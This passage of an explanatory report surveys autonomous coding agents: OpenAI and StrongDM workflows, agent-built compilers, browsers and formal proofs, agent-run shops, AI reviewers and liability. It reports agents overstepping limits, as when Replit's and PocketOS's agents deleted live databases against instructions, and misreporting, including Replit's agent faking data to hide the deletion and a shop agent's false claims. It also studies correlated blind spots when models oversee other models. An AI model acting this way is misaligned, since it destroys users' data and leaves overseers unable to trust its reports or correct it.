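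Later accounts went further, with Latent Space putting "0% human review" in its headline and saying that no human had reviewed the code before merging. In the interview, however, Lopopolo said that "most" human review now happened after merging, and compared this to leading a 500-person organisation, where a technical leader reads a sample of the code to see where teams are struggling. Lopopolo also described glancing at a change before approving it, and a process in which an agent passes finished work to a person, who accepts it or has the system delete it and start again. The evidence therefore suggests that review before merging is optional and probably rare, and that people read some of the code afterwards.

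The agents' reviews were lenient by design. At first, the agent that wrote the code acted on every comment from the reviewing agent, and some changes never got finished. The team then told reviewing agents to favor merging and leave out minor problems, and let the writing agent postpone or dispute comments. This kept work moving, but it makes approval from every reviewer weaker evidence of code quality than it sounds.

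The team also has few checks that can block a merge. When a test fails only some of the time, the team often lets the change through and reruns the test later. Lopopolo argues that when agents work this fast, mistakes are quick to fix and waiting holds up too much work, but concedes that the policy would be irresponsible on a team that produced less. The policy suits an early product with a few hundred users better than one where a single fault could expose customers' data.

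### What people still did

At OpenAI, people chose what to work on, turned users' comments into tests of success and judged the results. Because the product is a desktop application, the team releases it in versions, and a person decides when to prepare each one. Someone must then approve a short trial of the application before the team distributes it, so even a change that nobody has read reaches users only in a version that a person has approved.

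People also did the work that Codex handled badly, mainly building entirely new products and carrying out the hardest reorganisations of existing code. The team met for 45 minutes every day to keep track of what was in the product. Even so, a teammate once replaced the tool that Codex used to operate the application, and Lopopolo used the new version without knowing it had changed.

At StrongDM, people decided what to build, chose the scenarios and corrected the system when it went wrong. Designing the twins also took human judgment. Taylor, for example, chose client libraries as the standard to meet. According to the guide from May, people also decide how much risk to accept and what evidence would be convincing. A person who makes these decisions badly can cause a fault that no agent will catch, because the agents check the program against the scenarios they have.

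### What became of the two projects

By June 2026, Lopopolo's team was merging 70 pull requests per engineer per week, according to Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), a podcast summary. Tessl gives the starting rate as 3.5 a week, but Lopopolo's article gives 3.5 a day, so the increase was probably about fourfold rather than twentyfold. At the new rate, a team of seven would merge 490 changes a week, and reviewing each for ten minutes would take two people working full time. People still approved or rejected the clean-up changes that agents proposed.

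The project also led to Symphony, a system that assigns an agent to every open task on a project board and restarts any agent that stalls. OpenAI reports that Symphony increased the number of merged pull requests by 500% on some teams. Help Net Security's *OpenAI releases Symphony to automate Codex work through Linear* adds that the increase came in the first three weeks and that OpenAI does not plan to maintain Symphony as a product. Like Attractor, Symphony is mainly a written specification for others to build from.

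In Symphony, a developer reviews any new tasks that agents suggest before other agents start on them, and a person reviews the finished result, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Open-Sources Symphony, a SPEC.md for Autonomous Coding Agent Orchestration* (2026). Tessl quotes Zach Brock of OpenAI as saying the agent's goal is to "convince a human to merge this code". An agent could do that by explaining a faulty change persuasively, so the reviewer still needs evidence from outside the agent.

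On January 15, three weeks before McCarthy published the factory's methods, the access-control software company Delinea (2026) announced that it had agreed to buy StrongDM. Ordman (2026) reports in *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization* that Delinea completed the purchase on March 5. Delinea presented the deal as a way to combine the two companies' access-control products, so the sale is weak evidence that the factory was a commercial success.

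StrongDM ID, which gives AI agents verifiable identities, is the clearest link between the factory and paying customers. StrongDM's *Factory* lists it among the AI team's products. Two weeks after the purchase, Yubico (2026), which makes hardware security keys, announced a joint product with Delinea that works alongside StrongDM ID. They planned to offer the joint product to early customers from the second quarter, and are marketing it for software factories, among other uses. When an agent reaches a high-stakes step, such as deploying new software, the system stops until a person approves it with a physical key.

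The two teams' latest detailed accounts date from May and June 2026, so they don't show whether either team still worked this way at the end of the year.

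## What large programs have agents built from start to finish?

At StrongDM and OpenAI, people kept choosing features and judging results while the agents worked. In the projects below, which lasted from 14 hours to 24 days, people set one large goal at the start and left the agents to write nearly everything.

| Project | Agents and time | Size | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser (Cursor, January 2026) | Up to about 2,000 agents, about a week | Over 1 million lines | Web standards, screenshots, the Rust compiler |
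| C compiler (Anthropic, February 2026) | 16 agents, two weeks | 100,000 lines | Test suites and an existing compiler |
| Copy of gotree (MirrorCode, June 2026) | One model, 14 hours | Original has about 16,000 lines | The original program |
| Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic, August 2026) | Dozens of agents, 11 days | 13 million lines | A proof checker |
| Classification of finite simple groups (Axiom Math, October 2026) | Dozens of agents, 24 days | 43.1 million lines | A proof checker |

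### A C compiler

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can run. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a simple loop that each agent repeated endlessly. Each agent picked the next obvious problem, claimed it by writing a text file to a shared folder, merged its fix and started again. No agent directed the others, and none had internet access.

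Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests, because without a nearly perfect checker "Claude will solve the wrong problem". Existing compiler test suites supplied hundreds of independent tests, so each agent could work on a different failing one. The Linux kernel was harder to divide, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's fixes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC, a widely used C compiler, as a reference. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel ran, the randomly selected files were fine. If it crashed, the test program could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again, repeating this to narrow down the fault. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

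The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. The compiler builds Linux for three families of processor, passes 99% of most test suites, and can compile large programs such as the database PostgreSQL. It also has serious gaps. The code for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs must fit in 32 kilobytes, but the compiler's output for it was more than 60 kilobytes, so the compiler calls GCC for that step. The programs it produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and fixes kept breaking features that had worked.

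Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner concluded that agents now automate implementation, which makes design and long-term care of the code more important.

### Cursor's browser

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a much larger team of agents try to build a web browser. At first the agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file, much as Carlini's did. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents did only as much work as two or three, and that they avoided the hard problems. Carlini's agents may have done better because the test suites had already divided the work. Lin switched to a hierarchy in which planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue.

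The agents had several sources of feedback but no single test of success. In an interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin described copying the official web standards into the repository and having the agents compare screenshots with a reference image. The agents wrote in Rust, whose compiler catches many mistakes before a program runs. The project used trillions of tokens, but Lin doesn't give the cost in dollars.

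Two days after Cursor's announcement, the pseudonymous programmer embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the published code did not compile. The programmer checked the last 100 commits and found none that compiled cleanly, and Cursor had not pointed to any version that did. Lin told Willison that the agents were allowed to break the build briefly because waiting for every commit to be perfect would have slowed them all down. At their peak, the agents made thousands of commits an hour, and at that rate 100 commits cover six minutes or less. The browser may therefore have worked at some point, but Cursor had given readers no way to confirm that it did.

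Lin then published a newer version that fixed the build. In a demonstration for Willison, it displayed Wikipedia, CNN and a GitHub page slowly but well enough to use. JavaScript, which most modern sites need, was off because an agent had disabled it while other agents were still writing the code for it.

The second dispute was over how much existing code the agents had reused. Cursor's chief executive had described the rendering engine, the part that turns a page's code into a picture, as "from-scratch". nindalf, a commenter on Hacker News, pointed out that the browser used libraries from the Servo browser project to read HTML and style sheets, and another existing library to run JavaScript. Lin confirmed that the agents had chosen nearly all the libraries themselves. One agent had brought in a JavaScript engine so it could keep working while other agents built a new one. The agents had also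 copied in and modified Taffy, a library that handles two of the main ways of laying out a page. Lin said the agents should perhaps have written some of these parts themselves, but the instructions had never specified which. The engine was therefore not built from scratch, but nindalf also overstated the reuse by calling the result just Servo with extra steps.

Oliver Medhurst, a software engineer formerly at Mozilla, told The Register (*Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*) that it was impressive the browser worked at all, but that it was badly bloated and "definitely not a good browser engine". Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that the critic embedding-shapes then spent three days directing a single agent and produced a simple browser in 20,000 lines, with no outside Rust libraries. Cursor's browser had about 1.6 million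 lines. The two browsers do not do the same things, so the difference in length is only a rough sign of bloat.

### Rebuilding existing programs

In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, agents have to rebuild 25 existing programs. An agent can read the original program's documentation and run the program with any input, so it can answer almost any question about what its copy should do. It cannot see the source code or use the internet. The copy must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests that the agent never sees.

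Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands, for $251. The best copies passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case in a rarely used command. Epoch AI estimates that the same work would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. An attempt at a larger program ran much longer, for 19 days without human intervention, and cost $2,600.

According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 led at the benchmark's launch with 56%, but every model failed on the most complex programs. Clark (2026) notes that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

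The original programs are open source, so the models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI checked for signs of memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs without such signs and failed on others that had them. Memorisation therefore can't explain all of the results, though it may have helped. It may also have helped with the C compiler, since open-source compilers are almost certainly in the training data.

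### Two enormous proofs

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in such a language. This is slow because a proof written for people skips steps that seem obvious.

Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, ran a project that used a general-purpose internal model to finish a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians had expected a formal proof to take years. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote none of the mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem, though they occasionally sent notes about priorities.

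Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform from Peng's group at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a map of theorems and what each one depends on. An agent can prove a theorem by assuming the ones beneath it, while other agents prove those. Other agents usually checked that a new statement was true before work on it began. On the last morning, one agent approved a false statement because it had reasoned through one case instead of calculating it. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample. The run generated about six billion tokens, about 43 times as many as were generated in building the C compiler.

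In October, Axiom Math formalized a much longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups. Groups are the mathematical description of symmetry, and the classification is a complete list of the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians proved it over decades, in roughly 15,000 pages. This project involved more human direction. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) credits engineers and mathematicians with directing the agents, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors. The team also gave the agents a plan of the proof at the start.

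The agents could not simply translate the published proof, because parts of it were wrong. Axiom found 34 noteworthy problems. The most serious was in a 1986 argument that relied on a false claim. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that Axiom repaired the argument with the help of the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon. The repair needed a new theorem.

### What people must still check in a formal proof

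At 3,000 lines a day, one person would need about 17 years to read the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody has to, because Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks every step against fixed rules. The kernel also requires a proof of every theorem the proof relies on, down to the axioms.

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. If the statement had required *n* to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, it would have been true simply because no such number exists, and an agent could have proved it in a line or two.

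For Fermat's Last Theorem this risk is small. The statement is one line about whole numbers, and an independent tool confirmed that it matches the version in Mathlib, the main community library for Lean. The final statement doesn't use the agents' own definitions, so errors in those definitions could not weaken the result. The classification needs more care because its statement has to define many more objects, including sixteen infinite families of one type of group and 26 exceptional groups. If the definition of one family were loose enough to include every simple group, the theorem would be trivial. Experts therefore need to read those definitions, even if they never read the proof.

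People also have to check which assumptions a proof uses. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a few lines of nonsense that Lean marked as a valid proof. They used a bug in a function that extracts part of a text. For one extreme input, the function's mathematical definition gave an empty text, but its compiled version gave the whole text. That contradiction was enough to "prove" anything. The bug was outside Lean's kernel, and the fake proof could be detected because it listed an extra axiom, which amounts to trusting the compiled code.

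Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so this bug could not have affected it. The team rebuilt the whole proof as a single project and ran it through a second, independently written kernel.

### Does autonomy depend on having a checker?

The four clearest successes had a reference program, an extensive test suite or a proof checker. The browser had only partial feedback, and its result was the most disputed. While an agent works, an automatic checker finds mistakes that a person would otherwise have to find. During training, it also lets a company reward a model for correct answers. Newsroom America attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to this kind of training, which is harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm.

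The projects' defects also fit this explanation, since many involve qualities that the main checker did not measure. The compiler's tests checked whether the compiled programs were correct, and the programs it produces are correct but slow. Lean checks only whether a proof is valid, and by Claude's own assessment, about two in five theorem statements in the Fermat proof's files are word-for-word copies of statements in other files. When the team moved to a newer version of Lean, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs. Mathlib would not accept the code in this form.

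A good checker is not enough for an agent to build a large program. When Carlini tried the compiler project with Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, the resulting compiler could pass large test suites but could not compile any large real program. Lean was just as reliable during the failed attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem as during the successful one. MirrorCode gives every model the original program to compare against, but at launch no model succeeded on the hardest programs.

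Part of the pattern may also come from which projects people choose and publicise. Outsiders can quickly confirm success with a proof or a compiler. It is much harder to demonstrate the quality of a product when that quality is a matter of taste, so agents might have built a good one that never appeared on a list like this.

The closest thing to a counterexample is OpenAI's million-line product, which had neither a reference program nor hidden scenarios like those StrongDM used as a substitute. But people directed that project throughout, so it was not an unattended success. A smaller example comes from Cursor, where a long-running agent made video rendering in an upcoming product 25 times faster and could compare its work with the old version. The agent also added smooth zooming and motion blur, which have no obvious automatic test. Cursor merged the code, but Lin doesn't say how much people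 reviewed it first. In another experiment, an agent spent more than three weeks moving Cursor's own interface to a different framework. The new code passed the automatic checks, but Lin wrote that it "still needs careful review".

Agents do worse on ordinary business software, even when the tasks are far smaller than building a compiler. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested them on ten tasks from companies' private code, such as correcting bills, calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system. The best agent, running Claude Fable 5.1, completed 38.8% of its attempts, though ten tasks are too few for a precise comparison. Unfamiliar code is hard for several reasons, but one difference is that an agent rebuilding gotree can run the original whenever it is unsure what a command should do. An agent changing a billing system may have no equivalent, because the new rule isn't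 in the old program and may be known only to someone in the finance department.

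## What separates unread code from a product with no human gate?

A team that stops reading code, as StrongDM and OpenAI did, removes one human gate but keeps several others. A product with no human gate would also need agents to decide what customers want, run the service and deal with the consequences when something goes wrong.

| Stage | What agents have done alone | Human gate that usually remains |
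|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to offer | Picked and priced the stock of a small shop | A person picks the business and pays for it |
| Specifying | Drafted specifications from existing code | A person checks that they describe the right product |
| Building | Written programs of 100,000 lines and more | None at a few teams |
| Verifying | Tested programs and reviewed one another's changes | People choose the tests and the pass mark |
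| Releasing | Merged changes into the product | A person approves new versions or risky changes |
| Operating | Diagnosed faults; run a shop for weeks | People decide what the agent can access |
| Answering for harm | Nothing | A company or a person is liable |

### An agent in charge of a shop

A person set the goal for each of the software projects described so far, so the best evidence on agents that choose for themselves comes from retail experiments. In 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small office shop and decide what to stock and what to charge. A later experiment put an agent in charge of a vending machine in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom. The agent lost more than $1,000, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, and Anthropic concluded that its agents still needed substantial human support.

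Anthropic's partner in these experiments, Andon Labs, then opened a real shop in San Francisco. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) describes it as a controlled experiment in putting an AI system in charge of a whole business. The agent, Luna, hired staff and dealt with suppliers. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post written 13 days in, Luna reported growing revenue, deals with local artists and a new book club.

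Andon Labs' own reports were less flattering. Luna told callers that it had ordered tea from a particular supplier, though the shop doesn't sell tea. According to Resident (2026), it also made scheduling errors, left items without price tags and repeatedly ordered too many candles. People noticed these mistakes quickly, and most were easy to fix.

By June, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson had told Fortune (2026) that agents were running shops and cafés "without a single human decision-maker". Petersson has an interest in that claim, and it covers only the daily decisions, because Andon Labs chose the business and provided the lease. Staying open for a few weeks with a lease provided is also much easier than making a profit, so the experiment is better evidence that an agent can keep a simple business going than that it can choose a good one.

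### What the specification leaves out

Agents can also draft specifications, but people have good reason to check them. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a model write the specifications for 450 programming tasks and a second agent look for errors. Five security experts then reviewed every clause. The experts had already rewritten the original tests for many of the tasks, because a program could pass some of them just by containing the right comment.

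The benchmark measures what happens when a specification omits something important. Each task comes from a real security flaw, but the description covers only what the program should do. For example, a program that imports documents may handle ordinary archives correctly, yet let a specially made archive write files outside the intended folder. Hidden tests check whether the program works and then whether it withstands an attack.

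The six agents in the study produced working programs for 74% to 91% of the tasks. The best, Claude Fable 5, produced a program that both worked and resisted the attack for only 25% of the tasks. Ordinary code is probably safer, because Wu and colleagues built every task around a known weakness and favored difficult cases. Even so, a team that tests only what its users ask for would have accepted most of these flawed programs.

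Telling agents to be careful helps only partly. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that five leading agents copied flaws from the code around them. In real C and C++ projects, the gap in secure results between safe and unsafe surrounding code was 25% to 49%. Warnings about security or about copying bugs reduced the gap to between 11% and 32%.

Repairs can also introduce flaws. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines 170 cases in which an agent's work passed the basic checks but was not secure. In 52 of them, the agent had added a new vulnerability. Ten of those involved a password or secret key written directly into the code, a mistake most human reviewers would recognise if they read the line.

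### Can one model check another?

The obvious remedy is to have another agent review the code. Suppose two checkers each catch 90% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they miss the same faults, the second checker adds nothing, and 10% get through.

Most pairs fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact formula:

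both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of faults that each checker misses, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. To measure ρ, they had 15 models judge whether statements were true. They read the verdicts from the models' internal activity and found an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family, such as two versions of Llama, and 0.26 between models of different families. Written answers gave a similar correlation overall. Applied to two checkers that each miss 10% of faults, the formula gives these results:

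| How the two checkers are related | ρ | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1% |
| Different model families | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Same model family | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Identical blind spots | 1 | 10% |

A second checker is therefore well worth having, but it can let through three or four times as many faults as the simple calculation suggests. Raising one checker's catch rate from 90% to 95% would cut the same-family figure from 4.2% to 2.9%, a bigger gain than switching to a different family. In the experiments, switching families barely changed how often both models accepted the same false statement. Those statements were simple and were not code, so the correlations for code review could be quite different. Gorbett and colleagues expect the correlations may be higher when one model judges another's output.

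Better models may not solve the problem either. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

The best test on code repeats a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program and often failed on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) ran 48 programs, written by agents using various models and programming languages, on a million random inputs each. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 115 inputs, but they did so on 429. Many of these shared failures came from ambiguous or especially hard parts of the specification, and more checking against the same specification would not reliably fix them.

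Redundancy still helped a great deal. When three programs voted on each answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and about two thirds of the possible trios never failed. This method needs several complete programs whose answers a computer can compare, so it suits calculations better than user interfaces.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested ordinary review by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 43% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by another company's leading model raised this to only 57%. Two reviews by that other model did about as well, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from mixing models.

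Models recognise many of their own mistakes when asked to check. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 programs they had written and identified 70 as vulnerable. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* gives a similar average of 70%. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models updating old Python code caught, on average, about 68% of the cases in which they had accidentally changed what a program did, but one model caught all of its own errors and another approved all of its own. A catch rate can also overstate how good a reviewer is, because a reviewer that rejects everything will catch every fault.

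### Agents in teams check less

The number of agents on a project can also affect how carefully they check. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that teams of agents could do better work than a single agent but behave less ethically. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) then looked for the cause in *Aligning AI Teams*.

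In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each would exceed the budget.

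In some runs, one agent did the whole job. In others, a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but about 1 point with the weaker Sonnet 4.6. In another task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. How a model behaves when working alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

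Records of the sepsis runs show that teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it was missing patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. Each coder tended to stick to its own part. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the safety gap, but much less of the gap on the recommender.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and appoint one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their tasks forced a choice between safety and cost, so the gap may be smaller on work without such a conflict. But the finding applies directly to teams like OpenAI's, where agents approve one another's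 changes, because several approvals may provide little assurance if every reviewer assumes another agent has tested the whole program.

### Human reviewers miss a lot too

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that people should stop reviewing routine changes. Developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their time on review, yet earlier research at Microsoft found that it rarely catches deep logical bugs. Reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements. Monperrus expects reviewers to start approving agents' code without real scrutiny, because the code looks right, the tests pass and careful reading takes too long.

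This is a serious objection to treating human review as the safe default, since the bugs that Anthropic's automated reviewer caught had all got past people. Arithmetic also partly supports Monperrus, even if AI reviewers tend to miss the same faults. Suppose one AI reviewer misses 10% of faults. Adding a person who independently catches 30% of faults would reduce that to 7%, while adding a reviewer from another model family that catches 90%, but whose misses overlap with the first reviewer's, might reduce it to 3.3%.

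Monperrus's argument is weaker on whether agents are ready to take over. The paper offers no new experiment and relies heavily on benchmark scores, although maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass such a benchmark's tests. Monperrus proposes requiring several different models to agree as a safeguard, but Gorbett and colleagues' results show that agreement between models can hide many problems.

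Besides finding bugs, review spreads knowledge and keeps code easy to maintain, and the Microsoft research that Monperrus cites found these to be its main value. Stanford Law School warns that after years of people not reading the code, there may be nobody who can explain or repair a failure. Agents can write explanations on demand, as Monperrus points out, but those explanations come from the same kind of system that made the mistake.

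### Can agents maintain their own code?

A product has to keep working through many changes, and agents do worse when they build on their own earlier work. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) reports that leading models scored over 80% on isolated tasks but at most 38% when each task continued from the last. The models could still add features, but they kept breaking existing ones, and errors accumulated faster than the models could fix them.

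*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models by having them write programs from scratch and then extend them over three to eight rounds. In 77% of the runs, complexity became increasingly concentrated in functions that were already complicated. Repetitive or unnecessary code increased in about as many runs. Open-source projects written by people deteriorated less often and more slowly. Asking the models for cleaner code improved the initial version but did not slow the decline.

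However, later changes may fail mainly because the earlier code contains faults, rather than because it is messy. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, gave agents the same task twice, starting once from human developers' code and once from the agent's own. The agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code. The drop came from faults already in that code, since two thirds of the agents' starting points failed tests for earlier tasks. When their earlier code passed those tests, the agents did just as well as with the developers' code.

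That is encouraging for teams that don't read code, because a server can rerun every old test before each merge. Rerunning tests works only if they cover the behaviour that matters, and the agents in this study never saw the tests they were breaking. Each sequence contained only three changes, mostly to small projects, so untidy code could still cause trouble over hundreds of changes.

### When the agent has the keys

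A release is easier to automate when the team can reverse it. A server can send a new version to a few users, monitor it for errors and restore the old version if something breaks. But a team can't restore a deleted database without a separate backup, and several of the best-known accidents with coding agents involved deletion.

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's AI coding agent. He had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). It then invented data to cover up the error, according to the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025).

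PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, had a similar accident in April 2026. A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a problem while working on a test version of the product and decided to delete a storage volume. PointGuard AI's *AI Agent Deletes Production Database in Nine Seconds and Apologizes* explains that the agent used an access key created for an unrelated job. The key worked on the live system, the deletion required no confirmation, and the same command destroyed the backups. The service was down for 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

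Code review would not have prevented either accident, because both agents acted directly on live systems instead of proposing changes for someone to read. Instructions also failed. Lemkin had ordered a freeze, and PocketOS had told its agent not to run destructive commands unless explicitly asked (Chandler, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*). A key that couldn't delete live data, or a backup the agent couldn't reach, would have protected the data whatever the agent tried to do.

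Amazon's outages in March 2026 are harder to classify. Its retail website had four serious incidents in a week, including one that stopped customers from checking out for six hours. The Financial Times reported that an internal briefing had linked a series of incidents to "Gen-AI assisted changes". It also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

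Amazon disputes most of this. It says that only one incident involved an AI tool, that AI-written code caused none of them, and that it introduced no new approval requirement. By its account, an engineer was in the loop in that one incident but followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. But Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that someone removed the reference to AI from the briefing before the meeting, and that a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical systems. The public evidence doesn't settle whether AI-written code contributed to the incidents.

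An earlier incident involving Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, disrupted one of the company's cloud services in a single region in December 2025. Amazon blamed permissions for that disruption too, citing "misconfigured access controls", according to Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*.

Outages from faulty AI code may still be common. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had one. That figure doesn't show whether AI code fails more often than human code, since most organisations have had outages from both.

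### Who answers for unread code?

An agent can't pay damages, so responsibility for harm falls on a company or a person. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Someone injured by a defective program does not have to prove that its maker was careless, so the maker is liable whether or not anyone read the code. In a negligence claim, by contrast, a court asks whether the company took reasonable care, and a decision to skip review could count against it.

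The directive gives only individuals a right to compensation, so a business harmed by faulty access-control software would usually rely on its contract. Stanford Law School points out that software contracts still contain the same broad disclaimers as when engineers read every line. A customer who asks how the software was made may get an honest answer about scenarios and satisfaction scores, but no industry standard defines a good enough score. Stanford Law School suggests that a confident seller could offer a warranty tied to those scores, but it knows of no company that has done so. Insurers have no established way to price the risk.

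Responsibility is harder to assign when agents from several companies work together. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that emerging liability rules assume a single agent, while real systems often have one company's agent pass work to another's. If one company's coding agent misses a flaw, a second company's reviewer approves the code and a third company sells the product, each company can blame the others.

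Some rules require a named person to sign for a product. Under the EU's AI Act, the maker of a high-risk AI system must issue a signed declaration that the system meets the law, giving the signatory's name and position. EU law requires the same for medical devices. The signatory vouches for the whole product but need not have read its code.

Industry standards are often flexible about who or what checks code. PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, requires documented approval from an authorised party for changes to live systems, but lets automated tools review the code. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires someone other than the developer, or a tool that does an equivalent job, to carry out many of the checks on the most critical software. A company would have to show that an AI reviewer is equivalent, which is difficult when the reviewer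 may make the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the code. Even Monperrus would keep human approval for regulated code "where a named human must bear legal accountability".

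## How much of AI research do agents already do inside the labs?

AI companies use agents to develop their next models as well as their products. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published figures on how much of their AI research agents do. OpenAI reported that its agents work about three times as many hours as its research staff. Anthropic reported that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI R&D. Both companies say that people still decide what to research.

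Outsiders had little evidence before this. Most earlier data came from benchmarks, which may not reflect how much real work AI has taken over, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026). Records of actual use are better evidence, but the companies choose what to count and what to publish.

### Agent hours and spending at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers everyone in the company's research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. In mid-August, agents there ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was lower than the human total. Since 24 hours make three workdays, the August ratio is roughly what would result if each person kept one agent running around the clock.

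The ratio counts hours regardless of their results, so eight hours an agent spends fixing a serious bug count the same as eight hours it spends pursuing a bad idea. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the figure as "more than three days of research output" for every human day, but OpenAI did not measure output. The agents' true contribution could be smaller, because many runs fail, or larger, because successful runs often take much less time than a person would need.

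OpenAI also reports that, at the prices an outside customer would pay, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference (the computation needed to run a trained model) a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. StrongDM's daily target, for comparison, was $1,000 per engineer. The gap between OpenAI's median and 90th percentile means that a few people account for much of the total, so the ratio of 3.1 probably overstates how much a typical researcher relies on agents.

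Each of OpenAI's measures can rise without any more progress in research:

| Measure | What it counts | What else could raise it |
|---|---|---|
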